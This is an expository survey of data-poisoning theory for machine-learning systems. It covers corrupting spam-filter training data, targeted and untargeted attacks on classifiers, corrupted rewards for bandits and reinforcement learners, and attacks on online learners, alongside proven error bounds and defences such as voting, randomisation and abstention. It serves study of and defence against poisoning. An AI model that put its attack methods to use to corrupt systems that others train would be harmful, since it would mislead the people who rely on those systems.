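# Poisoning attacks on online, collaborative and reinforcement learners: what the bounds prove and what they assume

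## Poisoning, learners and the kinds of guarantee

A poisoning attack corrupts the data, rewards or updates that a machine-learning system trains on, so that the system learns something wrong or something the attacker chose. An early example targeted SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. An organisation may retrain the filter every week on incoming mail, some of which spammers write. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, added emails containing an entire English dictionary to the training set, labelled as spam. This raised the spam scores of ordinary words, so legitimate messages began to look like spam. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 of these emails (about 1%) were enough that most users would have had no reason to keep the filter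 on.

The dictionary emails really were spam, so all the labels were correct. Researchers call an attack clean-label when every example the attacker inserts is correctly labeled. Such attacks matter because checking the labels does not catch them.

A spammer who misspells a few words to get one message past a finished filter is using evasion rather than poisoning. The misspellings get that message through but don't change the filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), separates poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens after deployment. Backdoor attacks involve both stages. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input to trigger the error.

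### The learners

The simplest learner trains once on a fixed set of labelled examples and returns a classifier that never changes. An online learner has no separate training phase. For each input, it makes a prediction, receives the true label, and updates before the next input arrives. The retrained spam filter falls between the two.

A bandit algorithm picks one of several options, or "arms", in each round and sees only that arm's reward. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm first gets a description of the situation, such as a patient's record. A good bandit algorithm rarely tries arms that look bad, so an attacker who controls the rewards in the few rounds when it does controls nearly all the evidence about those arms.

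In reinforcement learning, the action also changes the situation the learner faces next. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a reward and the probability of each next state. For example, suppose a machine is either good or worn, and the learner can run or repair it. Running a good machine earns a reward of 5 and leaves it worn half the time. Running a worn machine earns a reward of 1 and leaves it worn. Repairing earns nothing and always leaves the machine good. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

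A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The Q-function of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected total reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy it satisfies

Q(state, action) = reward + ½ × (expected value of the best Q in the next state),

and for the machine this works out as follows.

| State | Run | Repair |
|---|---|---|
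| Good | 8 | 4 |
| Worn | 3 | 4 |

Running a good machine, for instance, is worth 5 + ½ × (½ × 8 + ½ × 4) = 8. The larger entry in each row gives the best policy, which is to run a good machine and repair a worn one. Now suppose an attacker changes only one number, raising the reward that the learner sees for running a worn machine above its true value of 1. Once that reward passes 2, running a worn machine appears to be worth more than repairing it, and a learner that calculates correctly will never repair a worn machine again.

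This MDP is tabular, meaning the learner can keep a separate entry for every state and action. When there are too many states for that, theorists often assume a linear MDP, whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features of the state and action.

Finally, several parties may train one model together. They can pool their data, or each can keep its data local and send model updates to a server that combines them, which is called federated learning. In either setup, a hostile party can influence the model without breaking into any system.

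### The PAC guarantee

What can a learner promise? For classifiers the standard answer is Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, from 1984. As Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out, there is an unknown distribution D over inputs and an unknown target rule f from a known class of classifiers. The learner receives m independent examples labelled by f and outputs a classifier h. It is a PAC learner if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is one finite m, the same for every D and every f in the class, with which

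Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for a fresh x drawn from D,

holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples. The ε allows for rare cases that no reasonable sample would contain, and the δ for an unlucky sample.

The number of examples needed can be small. Suppose each object has 20 yes/no attributes and the target is a conjunction of some of them ("red and metal and not round"). There are about 3.5 billion such rules. For a finite class, (1/ε)(ln(number of rules) + ln(1/δ)) examples suffice for any algorithm that finds a rule consistent with its sample, so 532 examples give at most 5% error (ε = 0.05) with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01).

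Infinite classes need another measure of size. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of cut-offs on a line ("positive if above c") has d = 1, because a cut-off can give any single point either label, but no cut-off can label the lower of two points positive and the upper one negative.

The setting so far is realizable, meaning that some classifier in the class is perfect. In the agnostic setting, the class may have no perfect classifier, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best one. A class can lack a perfect classifier even when the labels have no noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical scan detailed enough to determine whether an abnormality is present, but by a rule too complex for the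 chosen class.

Up to constant factors, the optimal sample sizes are

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting,
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one,

as *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) records. Halving the error thus costs twice the data in one case and four times in the other. The realizable bound resisted proof for decades, until Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the last logarithmic factor. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, then settled how the rate changes between the two settings. If the best classifier in the class has error L*, their learner's excess error after n examples is of order √(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n, and the square-root term vanishes when L* = 0. The constant in front is 7 × 10⁸, so the formula gives a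 rate and no usable sample size.

All of this rests on four assumptions, and poisoning can break each of them.

1. The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
2. Test inputs come from that same distribution. Servedio's illustration is an animal that has learned which plants to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.
3. The test input is independent of the training data. Targeted poisoning violates this, because the attacker knows the input on which the learner should fail and picks the training data to suit.
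4. Error is an average over D. A filter with 1% error may make all its errors on one person's mail.

### Regret

PAC learning judges the classifier that comes out at the end and forgives whatever happened on the way. A bandit or an online learner has no end in that sense, so theorists charge it for every round. Its regret after T rounds is

(total reward of the best fixed choice in hindsight) − (total reward of the learner),

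where the "choice" is an arm for a bandit and a policy for a reinforcement learner. If regret grows like √T, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than T is a no-regret learner.

PAC guarantees and regret bounds cannot always be converted into each other. To get a regret bound from a PAC-style guarantee for reinforcement learning, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, had to define a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which holds for every ε at once.

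Some regret bounds hold for any sequence, even one an attacker wrote, but the attacker then also determines the benchmark against which regret is measured. The learner that runs its worn machine forever has no regret by the rewards it saw, although by the true rewards it loses in every round. For bandits, *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) cites a conversion between two definitions of regret under corruption, which adds a term of the order of the total corruption. This term does no harm when the corruption is small, but it ruins the guarantee when the corruption grows with T.

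### What the attacker chooses

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker can corrupt, which may be labels alone, whole examples, rewards, or the updates that a participant sends. They also differ in aim. An untargeted attack, like the dictionary emails, degrades the learner's overall performance, while a targeted one tries to change its output on particular inputs. Nelson and colleagues also simulated a targeted attack by a contractor who wants a rival's bid sent to the spam folder. With 300 attack emails and correct guesses at only 30% of the words in the bid, they changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages. Attacks on reinforcement learners often try to make the learner adopt a whole target policy, such as "never repair".

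Attackers also differ in what they know. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the data, the model and its settings, from black-box attackers, who know next to nothing, with grey-box attackers in between. A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against the others. However, an attack that needs full knowledge is weaker evidence of danger to a real system than one that needs less.

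An oblivious attacker fixes all corruptions in advance, while an adaptive attacker reacts to the sample the learner has drawn or, in a sequential problem, to what the learner does. With bandits, it also matters whether the corruption comes before or after the learner pulls an arm. For fixed samples, Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that any algorithm that withstands an oblivious attacker can be made to withstand an adaptive one by using more data. If the algorithm needs n examples against the oblivious attacker, the learner collects a larger sample and runs the algorithm on a random subset of n. An adaptive attacker who has seen the larger sample cannot tell which examples the algorithm will use.

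However, the proof requires a much larger sample, of order n⁴ multiplied by factors for the required precision and the number of ways to corrupt an example, so 1,000 examples become something like 10¹². Some increase is unavoidable, and on infinite domains later work found a task that is possible against an oblivious attacker but impossible against an adaptive one. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who watches a bandit algorithm round by round.

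### Four ways to state a budget

No learner survives an attacker who may change everything, so every theorem grants the attacker a budget. It may be

- a fraction η of the examples, which the attacker picks after seeing them all ("nasty noise"),
- a probability p that each example, independently, falls into the attacker's hands ("malicious noise"),
- a number k of the participants,
- a total amount C of change to the rewards.

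The harm that "10% corruption" can do depends on whether the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. Under nasty noise, the attacker chooses a fraction η of the examples, while under malicious noise each example is open to corruption with probability p. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, recall that, for almost any concept class, no deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2η under nasty noise or p/(1 − p) under malicious noise. At 10% corruption, these limits are 20% and about 11%. The limit is higher under nasty noise because the attacker can remove the examples that would have revealed the right answer.

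One might hope for a fixed exchange rate of about two, but there isn't one. When an efficient algorithm must work for every distribution, Blanc and colleagues show that tolerating one kind of noise implies tolerating the other at the same rate, with roughly that loss of accuracy. When the inputs follow a known distribution, the gap can be as large as one likes. For any factor r there is a class that an efficient algorithm learns well under malicious noise at some rate, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. (This assumes that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does.)

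Changing the unit of corruption from examples to participants changes the answer more drastically. Suppose ten hospitals hold equally many records and an attacker controls a tenth of the total. If the attacker can pick records from any hospital, the 20% floor remains however much data arrives. If the tenth is one whole hospital, *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) shows that the learner can approach the best possible error. Nine intact datasets remain to compare with one another, whereas scattered corruption may leave none. The paper's bound on the excess error has one term for the sampling error of the honest data and another for six times the corrupted share times the sampling error of a single source, and both vanish as each source grows.

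Corrupting participants at random is not equivalent to corrupting each example independently. An attacker who controls k of N participants, chosen at random, controls each example with probability k/N, but controls all of a participant's examples together. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018) point out in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* that earlier proofs for independent tampering fail for this reason. They combine the two budgets by letting the attacker control k participants and shift each one's data by at most p in statistical distance. Some attack within these limits raises the error on a chosen test example by order p·k/N. This does not contradict the hospital example, because they assume a learner that already errs at a constant rate and let honest participants have different distributions.

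The spam filter is an everyday example of the same problem. The dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages but contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

Papers that measure corruption by a total amount C define that total differently. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* sums the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, whether or not the learner pulls that arm. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) sums only the changes to rewards that the learner observes. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) counts corrupted rounds, no matter how small the corruption. If an attacker shifts one arm's reward by 0.5 in 200 rounds, and the learner pulls that arm in 10 of them, C is 100 under the first definition, 5 under the second and 200 under the third.

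To compare a bound on total corruption, C, with a bound on the fraction of corrupted rounds, C has to grow with the number of rounds, T. An attacker who corrupts 1% of rounds by the maximum of 1 has C = T/100. A standard bandit bound, of order C plus a term in log T, then allows a loss of order 0.01 per round however long the learner runs, so the learner is no longer guaranteed to be no-regret. The bound in *Taming the Monster Every Context* is of order √(T·D·C) once C dominates, where D measures the complexity of the problem. For the same attacker, it allows a loss of order 0.1 × √D per round.

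## A classifier trained on a fixed sample

If a learner trains only once, an attacker has one chance to corrupt its data. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that malicious noise at rate p gives an error limit of p/(1 − p), which many papers write as η/(1 − η).

### Untargeted poisoning

The proof constructs two situations that no learner can tell apart. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a version that needs only two kinds of input. Suppose a mail filter receives newsletters and invoices, and invoices make up a share ε of the mail. Newsletters are legitimate. Invoices are either all legitimate or all spam, and the filter has to learn which. Whenever the attacker gets hold of an example, they replace it with an invoice that carries the wrong label. The learner then receives

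- a newsletter with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε),
- a correctly labelled invoice with probability (1 − p)ε,
- a wrongly labelled invoice with probability p.

If (1 − p)ε = p, the two labels are equally common among the invoices, and the data look the same whether invoices are legitimate or spam. Whichever label the filter chooses, it is wrong about every invoice in one of the two cases, and its error is then ε = p/(1 − p).

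For p = 1% this comes to 1.01%. The attacker controls about 100 of 10,000 messages and turns them all into mislabelled invoices. One in 99 of the other 9,900 is an honest invoice, so there are 100 honest invoices and about 100 mislabelled ones. With a million messages there would be about 10,000 of each, so more data does not help. The limit is a worst case, though. If invoices were 5% of the honest mail, about 495 honest ones would outnumber the attacker's 100.

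Random mislabelling does far less harm. If each label flips with probability η < ½, a classifier with true error E disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)E, as Diochnos shows. The best classifier still has the lowest disagreement, so with enough data a learner can reach any error rate above zero. For the 3.5 billion conjunctions, 532 clean examples were enough for 5% error with 99% confidence. With 20% of the labels flipped, the corresponding bound rises to about 60,600 examples.

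Letting an attacker choose which of the randomly selected labels to flip does not change the sample size. The harm comes from the power to change inputs. In the mail example, the attacker turns newsletters into invoices until there are as many false invoices as honest ones. If the attacker could only flip labels, they could flip the labels on only about one invoice in a hundred.

In 2002, Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz found that the limit rises to 2η under nasty noise, where the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. The invoice example also shows why. Suppose invoices make up 2% of the mail, or about 200 of 10,000 messages. With a budget of 1%, the attacker can relabel 100 of them, leaving 100 with each label. Each change counts twice because it removes an honest label and adds a false one. Under malicious noise, the attacker rarely gets to change an honest invoice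 and can do little more than add falsely labelled ones.

Blanc and colleagues note that randomised classifiers can do better than either limit. In the mail example, a filter that labels each invoice by coin toss misclassifies half of them on average, so its expected error is half the limit.

With unlimited computing time, a learner can come within a constant factor of these limits by searching the class for the classifier that agrees with the most examples. Doing so efficiently is harder. Blanc and colleagues study efficient algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, meaning two examples with the same input and opposite labels. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η under a known distribution, some efficient learner tolerates nasty noise at rate cη, for any fixed c below one half. The arbitrarily large gaps between the two kinds of noise therefore arise only for algorithms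 that use contradictory pairs. These pairs are useful evidence because the attacker must have written at least one of the two examples.

Nasty noise also makes it unreliable to follow the routine practice of training several models and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. The attacker has seen all the data, so the models and the held-out examples are no longer independent. Blanc and colleagues proved that a more careful procedure still works but needs a larger sample.

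### An attacker who knows the test input

The limits so far do not depend on the VC dimension d of the class. That changes once the attacker knows which input the classifier will face. Targeted poisoning goes like this:

1. The attacker picks a distribution D over labelled examples.
2. Chance supplies n training examples and one target example (x, y), all independent draws from D.
3. The attacker sees all of them and replaces up to ηn of the training examples with anything they like.
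4. The learner trains on the result without knowing x.
5. The attacker wins if the classifier gives x the wrong label.

The learner's error is the probability that the attacker wins. The attacker can prepare a different corruption for every target, whereas in untargeted poisoning one corrupted sample has to serve for all test inputs. (Attackers who may only add correctly labelled examples, or whose corruption stays within a few sources, face other limits.)

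*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best achievable error in the realizable setting is of order dη. The proof that it cannot be lower uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One input is common, and each of the others has probability η/2, so the target is a rare input with probability (d − 1)η/2. A rare input appears ηn/2 times on average in the training data, so at least half the time it appears no more than ηn times, and the attacker can relabel every copy. The learner can then only guess, because the class allows any combination of labels and the other inputs therefore give no information about the target's label. The error is at least dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. An untargeted attacker would have to divide the same budget among all the rare inputs.

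In the matching defence, the learner splits its data into about 7ηn parts, trains a separate classifier on each and predicts by majority vote. For n = 100,000 and η = 0.1%, that means 700 parts of about 143 examples each, and an attacker who changes 100 examples can affect at most 100 parts.

The proof starts from the fact that the attacker can affect at most a sixth of the votes. If fewer than a sixth of the classifiers would have been wrong about x on clean data, then fewer than a third are wrong after the attack, and the majority is right. So the attacker can make the majority wrong only on inputs that at least a sixth of the classifiers would get wrong when trained on clean data. By Markov's inequality, the probability of drawing such an input is at most six times the average error of a single classifier trained on clean data. Each part has about 1/(7η) examples, and a good learner trained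 on that many has average error at most 7dη, so the probability is at most 42dη.

Larger parts give more accurate classifiers but fewer of them, so the attacker reaches a larger share. The right size depends on η and not on n, so additional data produces more classifiers without making any of them more accurate, and the bound stays at 42dη however large the sample. If η shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, the error can vanish, as Ji Gao, Amin Karbasi and Mohammad Mahmoody showed in 2021.

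The vote's one practical drawback is that a majority vote of linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. For learners that must output a single linear classifier, Hanneke and colleagues could prove only a bound of 20d³η, and they left open whether the cubic dependence on d is necessary.

### When no classifier is perfect

Targeted poisoning does more damage in the agnostic setting. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the best achievable excess error (the error beyond that of the best classifier in the class) is √(dη) up to logarithmic factors. This is larger than dη, because dη is below 1 in any case of interest.

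The lower bound comes from a problem with only one input, whose label is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability b. The learner sees n tosses and predicts the next one. The attacker knows the next toss and may alter a fraction η of the earlier ones. Without poisoning, the learner could estimate b and always predict the more likely outcome.

Let F(b) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after clean tosses with bias b. A good learner has F near 0 at b = ½ − √η and near 1 at b = ½ + √η, because otherwise its excess error is of order √η even without an attack. So F must rise from about 0 to about 1 over an interval of length 2√η. This interval contains 1/√η steps of length 2η, so F must rise by about √η on at least one of them.

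The attacker sets the bias b to the middle of that step. If the next toss is a 1, they alter the data to look like tosses with bias b − η, and if it is a 0, like tosses with bias b + η. The learner then predicts 1 less often when 1 is correct than when 0 is, and its excess error is at least half the rise in F over the step. For η = 1%, the interval runs from 40% to 60% and has ten steps. If F rises from 0 to 1 over the interval, it rises by at least 0.1 in some step, which gives an excess error of about five percentage points.

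With d coins, each coin accounts for about n/d of the tosses. An attacker who uses the whole budget on the target coin can alter a fraction dη of its tosses, which gives √(dη). The learner might work out one coin's bias from the others, so Chornomaz and colleagues draw every bias independently at random from a distribution that is hard for all learners.

For any learner, there is one fixed distribution on which the attacker forces an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes, so it does not need a different distribution for every sample size.

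#### Why deterministic learners fail

Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side has come up more often. After a million tosses, one side typically leads by around a thousand. An attacker who knows the next toss can easily make the opposite side the majority, so the learner is wrong almost every time, although the best possible error is only ½.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has such a weak point. As the bias b goes from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts 1 also goes continuously from 0 to 1, so at some bias it equals ½. (A learner that predicts 1 after seeing only zeros fails anyway.) At this bias, changing a small fraction of the tosses can reverse the prediction for nearly every sample. For a million tosses, changing about 3,800 (0.4%) is enough in all but one case in a million, and the fraction needed shrinks as n grows.

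Hanneke and colleagues state this result as an error of at least 2·OPT, where OPT is the error of the best classifier in the class. Chornomaz and colleagues cite the same paper for an error close to 1. Both are correct, but the 2·OPT statement is weaker than what the 2022 proof shows. The proof gives an error of 1 − O(1/n) on a coin for which OPT is at most ½. Since 2·OPT is then at most 1, an error near 1 is about 2·OPT or more.

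Its form complements a positive result in the same paper, which shows that the deterministic vote over parts of the data achieves an error of at most a constant times OPT, plus a term of order dη. A deterministic learner can therefore do well when OPT is small, but it cannot have the usual agnostic guarantee of OPT plus a term that vanishes with η.

#### How randomness helps

In the coin example, a randomised learner can draw about 1/η of the tosses at random and predict their majority. If η = 0.1%, it uses 1,000 tosses, of which the attacker has altered about one on average. One side typically leads by a few dozen tosses, so the attacker rarely changes the prediction, and the excess error is of order √η.

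This does not carry over directly to other classes, where a few changes in a small sample may produce a very different classifier. Chornomaz and colleagues instead choose at random among the classifiers themselves. From a finite class of m classifiers they pick h with probability proportional to

exp(−t × error of h on the training data).

A larger t makes accurate classifiers more likely to be chosen, but it also makes the choice more sensitive to corruption. Altering a fraction η of the examples moves every training error by at most η, which changes each classifier's probability of being chosen by a factor of at most e^(2tη). The attacker can therefore change the prediction on x with probability at most 4tη. Choosing at random also reduces accuracy by up to (log m)/t. With t = √((log m)/η), these two bounds add up to 5√(η log m), plus a sampling error that vanishes as n grows.

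With 1,000 classifiers and η = 0.01%, t is about 263. A classifier with one percentage point more error than another is then only 7% as likely to be chosen, which keeps the learner accurate. The attacker can change any classifier's odds of being chosen by only about 5%. Apart from sampling error, the excess is at most 13%.

For an infinite class, the learner first draws about √(d/(4η)) examples from one half of the training data and keeps one classifier for each way the class can label them. It then applies the weighting to this finite list, using the other half of the data. For d = 100 and η = 0.1%, it draws 158 examples, few enough that on average less than one is corrupt.

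All this assumes private randomness, meaning that the attacker cannot see the learner's random draws. With public randomness, the attacker sees them before corrupting the data. The simple coin strategy then fails, because an attacker who knows which 1,000 tosses will count can alter exactly those. A learner whose random draws are known is deterministic, so public randomness might seem to defeat every strategy.

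Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any learner with private randomness can be converted into one that does at least as well with public randomness. The new learner computes the probability that the old one would predict 1 on x. It then draws a random number r between 0 and 1, which the attacker can see, and predicts 1 if r is no larger than that probability. Suppose the correct label is 1, the probability is 0.70 on clean data, and the attacker can push it down to 0.65. The attack succeeds against the old learner 35% of the time. It succeeds against the new one when r is above 0.65, which also happens 35% of the time. Seeing r tells the attacker whether the attack will work, but it does not help them push the probability any lower.

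The argument against deterministic learners relies on the attacker choosing a coin exactly at the learner's tipping point. It fails here because, with public randomness, the tipping point depends on r, and the attacker has to choose the coin before r is known.

#### An example with constants

The last column gives the error that the theorems prove an attacker can force on a worst-case distribution, for a class with d = 100 and an attacker who controls η = 0.1% of the data, or 100 of 100,000 examples. For nasty noise, the result applies to deterministic classifiers.

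| Attack | Error scales as | Value without constants | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, nasty noise | 2η | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Targeted, realizable | dη | 10% | 0.3% |
| Targeted, agnostic (excess error) | √(dη) | 32% | 0.9% |

The upper bounds for targeted poisoning are 42dη in the realizable case and 36√(dη)·log(e/(dη)) in the agnostic case. With d = 100 and η = 0.1%, both exceed 100%, so they guarantee nothing. For the vote, the reason is that each classifier would have to learn a class of VC dimension 100 from 143 examples. At the same d, the realizable bound drops below 100% once the attacker controls less than one example in 4,200, and the agnostic bound does so only at about one in 23 million. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and the true error may be far below both bounds. The theorems establish how the error grows with d and η, but they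 leave almost any error rate possible for an attacker with 0.1% of the data.

### Certificates for single predictions

A per-prediction certificate is a number k such that a given prediction stays the same whichever k training examples an attacker replaces. A loan applicant can use it to check whether poisoning could have changed the decision on their own loan, which they cannot learn from an average error rate.

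Computing the largest valid k can be infeasible because it means checking every possible corrupted sample. Hanneke and colleagues point out that voting over separate parts gives a valid k with little extra computation. Each example belongs to one part and can change at most one vote. If 600 of 700 classifiers vote to approve a loan and 100 vote to reject it, an attacker needs to change 250 votes to produce a tie, so the decision is safe against any 249 replacements. The learner can compute this number from its data, even if they are already corrupt. If the attacker replaced no more than 249 examples, clean data would have led to the same decision.

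The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. A classifier that approves every loan would receive a perfect certificate each time. Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum, Steve Hanneke and Dravyansh Sharma studied the harder problem of certifying that a prediction is correct, also in 2022.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset and who knows nothing about the victim's training except that it will produce a linear classifier. They define the robustness of a prediction as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test input the label the attacker wants. In a set of 1,404 handwritten digits, flipping two labels was enough for some linear classifier to fit all the training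 labels and classify one image of a 0 as a 4.

Deciding whether the robustness lies below a given number is NP-complete, so the method computes a lower and an upper bound instead. For the lower bound, it splits the data into small parts, solves an optimisation problem exactly for each part and adds up the results. The sum cannot exceed the true value, because any solution for the whole dataset also solves every part. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, trains a linear classifier and counts the original examples that the classifier gets wrong. This count is an upper bound because flipping those labels makes the classifier fit perfectly.

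Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 11 flips among the 1,404 digits (under 1%) to 3,548 among 11,200 loan records (32%). On five datasets it was around 4% or less. The average lower bound was below one flip on 11 of the 15, which leaves a very wide gap between the bounds. Some individual predictions had higher lower bounds. In a census dataset of 80,136 records, the lower bound was zero for most predictions but above 500 for 5% of them.

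The low upper bounds show that a suitable linear classifier exists after a few flips, but training may not produce it, so a few flips may not be enough in practice. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and retrained, the digit classifier gave the attacker's label only 17% of the time, and the census classifier 33%. Success rates exceeded 90% only on datasets where the average upper bound was at least 1,100 flips. Even so, their method got the attacker's label more often than an earlier one that requires knowledge of the victim's model, on every dataset except two versions of a set of student essays.

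High values also need careful interpretation. The definition requires a classifier that fits every label, so it counts even the examples that any linear classifier would get wrong without an attack. A noisy dataset therefore scores as robust partly because linear classifiers fit it badly. Unlike the vote, the lower bound does not give a certificate, because a real learner tolerates some training errors and its prediction may change after fewer flips than the bound.

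## An online classifier that may abstain

When a spam filter updates after every message, one hostile message can both evade the filter and poison it. Suppose the attacker cannot falsify labels and the filter always learns afterwards whether each message was spam. In the worst case, these conditions give the filter no protection.

### Binary search as an attack

Suppose every message has a score between 0 and 1 and is spam if the score exceeds an unknown cut-off. The attacker sends a message with score 0.5. If the filter predicts spam, the message turns out to be legitimate and the cut-off lies higher. If the filter predicts legitimate, the message turns out to be spam and the cut-off lies lower. The attacker then repeats this with a score in the middle of the remaining interval. The filter is wrong every time, although some cut-off always fits all the labels so far.

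This attacker does not need to make up the true labels as they go along, because a cut-off fixed in advance works nearly as well. Suppose the attacker draws the cut-off at random and sends the scores that a binary search for it would visit. Given what the filter has seen so far, each new label is equally likely to be either of the two, so the filter errs half the time on average.

Cut-offs have VC dimension 1, so they are easy to learn from random messages. But the VC dimension concerns a fixed set of inputs, and here each input depends on the labels before it. The Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s, takes this into account. It is the depth of the largest binary tree of inputs in which the two branches at each input stand for its two labels and some classifier in the class fits the labels along every path. An attacker who walks down the tree can force a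 mistake at every level, and Littlestone found an algorithm that never makes more mistakes than that. For cut-offs on a continuous line the tree has no bottom, so the dimension is infinite. (With only a million possible cut-offs, it would be 19.)

### The injection model

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, proposed a setting between random and fully hostile inputs. At the start, the attacker picks a distribution of clean inputs and a target classifier from a known class. Each of the T rounds then goes like this:

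1. The attacker decides whether to inject an input.
2. If they inject one, it can be any input at all. Otherwise chance draws one from the clean distribution.
3. The learner predicts 0 or 1 or abstains, without knowing where the input came from.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. In return, the attacker may inject any number of inputs.

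This way of counting suits cases where abstaining means falling back on something slow but safe. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts on the work early. A wrong guess wastes effort, while waiting only loses the speed-up, which there is no need to provide to an attacker.

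Abstaining solves the problem for cut-offs. The learner abstains whenever a score falls in the gap between the highest legitimate score and the lowest spam score so far. Outside the gap the label is certain, so the learner never errs, and an attacker's binary search causes only abstentions that carry no penalty. Among any n clean messages, at most two lie in the gap left by the others. These are the nearest ones on each side of the cut-off, and the latest message is one of them with probability at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, this adds up to fewer than 29 abstentions on clean messages on average. Injected messages can only narrow the gap, so the bound still holds when they are present.

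The same caution fails for slightly richer classes. Suppose spam scores fill an unknown interval, and every message so far has been legitimate. Any new message might fall in a tiny spam interval that contains none of the earlier ones, so the cautious learner abstains forever. Goel and colleagues let the learner risk an informative mistake. If it predicts "legitimate" for any score between two legitimate neighbours, it errs at most once, because the mistake reveals where the interval is.

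### When the learner knows the clean distribution

To do this for any class, the learner needs a measure of how much it would gain from a mistake. Goel and colleagues used the shattering probability ρₖ, the probability that the remaining classifiers can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. Their algorithm worked on one value of k at a time, from d down to 1. It made on the order of d² log T mistakes and, in expectation, abstained on at most 6d clean inputs. They conjectured that d² could be reduced to d.

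Blanchard and colleagues proved the conjecture in November 2026 by combining all values of k in a weighted shattering potential,

Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

where ρ₀ is 1 as long as any classifier remains. For each input, the learner calculates what Θ would become under either label. It abstains if both values exceed ¾ of the current Θ, and otherwise predicts the label with the larger value.

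If the prediction is wrong, the true label is the one with the smaller value, so Θ shrinks to ¾ or less. It starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which leaves room for at most

d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

mistakes.

The weights ensure that the learner rarely abstains on clean inputs. When it abstains, the two possible values of Θ add up to more than 1.5Θ. Their sum can exceed Θ only because of sets of k inputs that the classifiers can still label in every way, whichever label the new input x gets. Adding x to such a set gives k + 1 inputs that the classifiers can also label in every way. If x is clean, these are k + 1 clean draws, and Θ gives sets of k + 1 inputs β times the weight of sets of k. The excess is therefore at most Θ/β on average, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds Θ/2, as abstaining requires, with probability at most 2/β.

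For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, setting β = T gives at most 480 mistakes and two expected clean abstentions, however many inputs the attacker injects. The 2023 bounds are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions.

For cut-offs, Θ is 1 + βg, where g is the share of clean messages that fall in the gap. While g is at least one in a million, this learner never abstains. It predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the larger part of the gap, so every mistake at least halves g. After 20 mistakes, g is below one in a million, and the learner can make at most two more mistakes.

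Both algorithms need the exact shattering probabilities. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that naively estimating the quantities the 2023 algorithm uses would take a number of clean samples that grows like T to a power of order d. Computing the potential also typically takes time exponential in d.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

The learner could try to estimate these probabilities from past inputs. For ρ₁, it could compute the share of past inputs whose label would be uncertain if that input were removed and the rest kept. But an attacker can drive this share towards zero by sending many copies of one message, since each copy determines the label of the others. This lowers the estimate without giving the learner any new information about clean messages.

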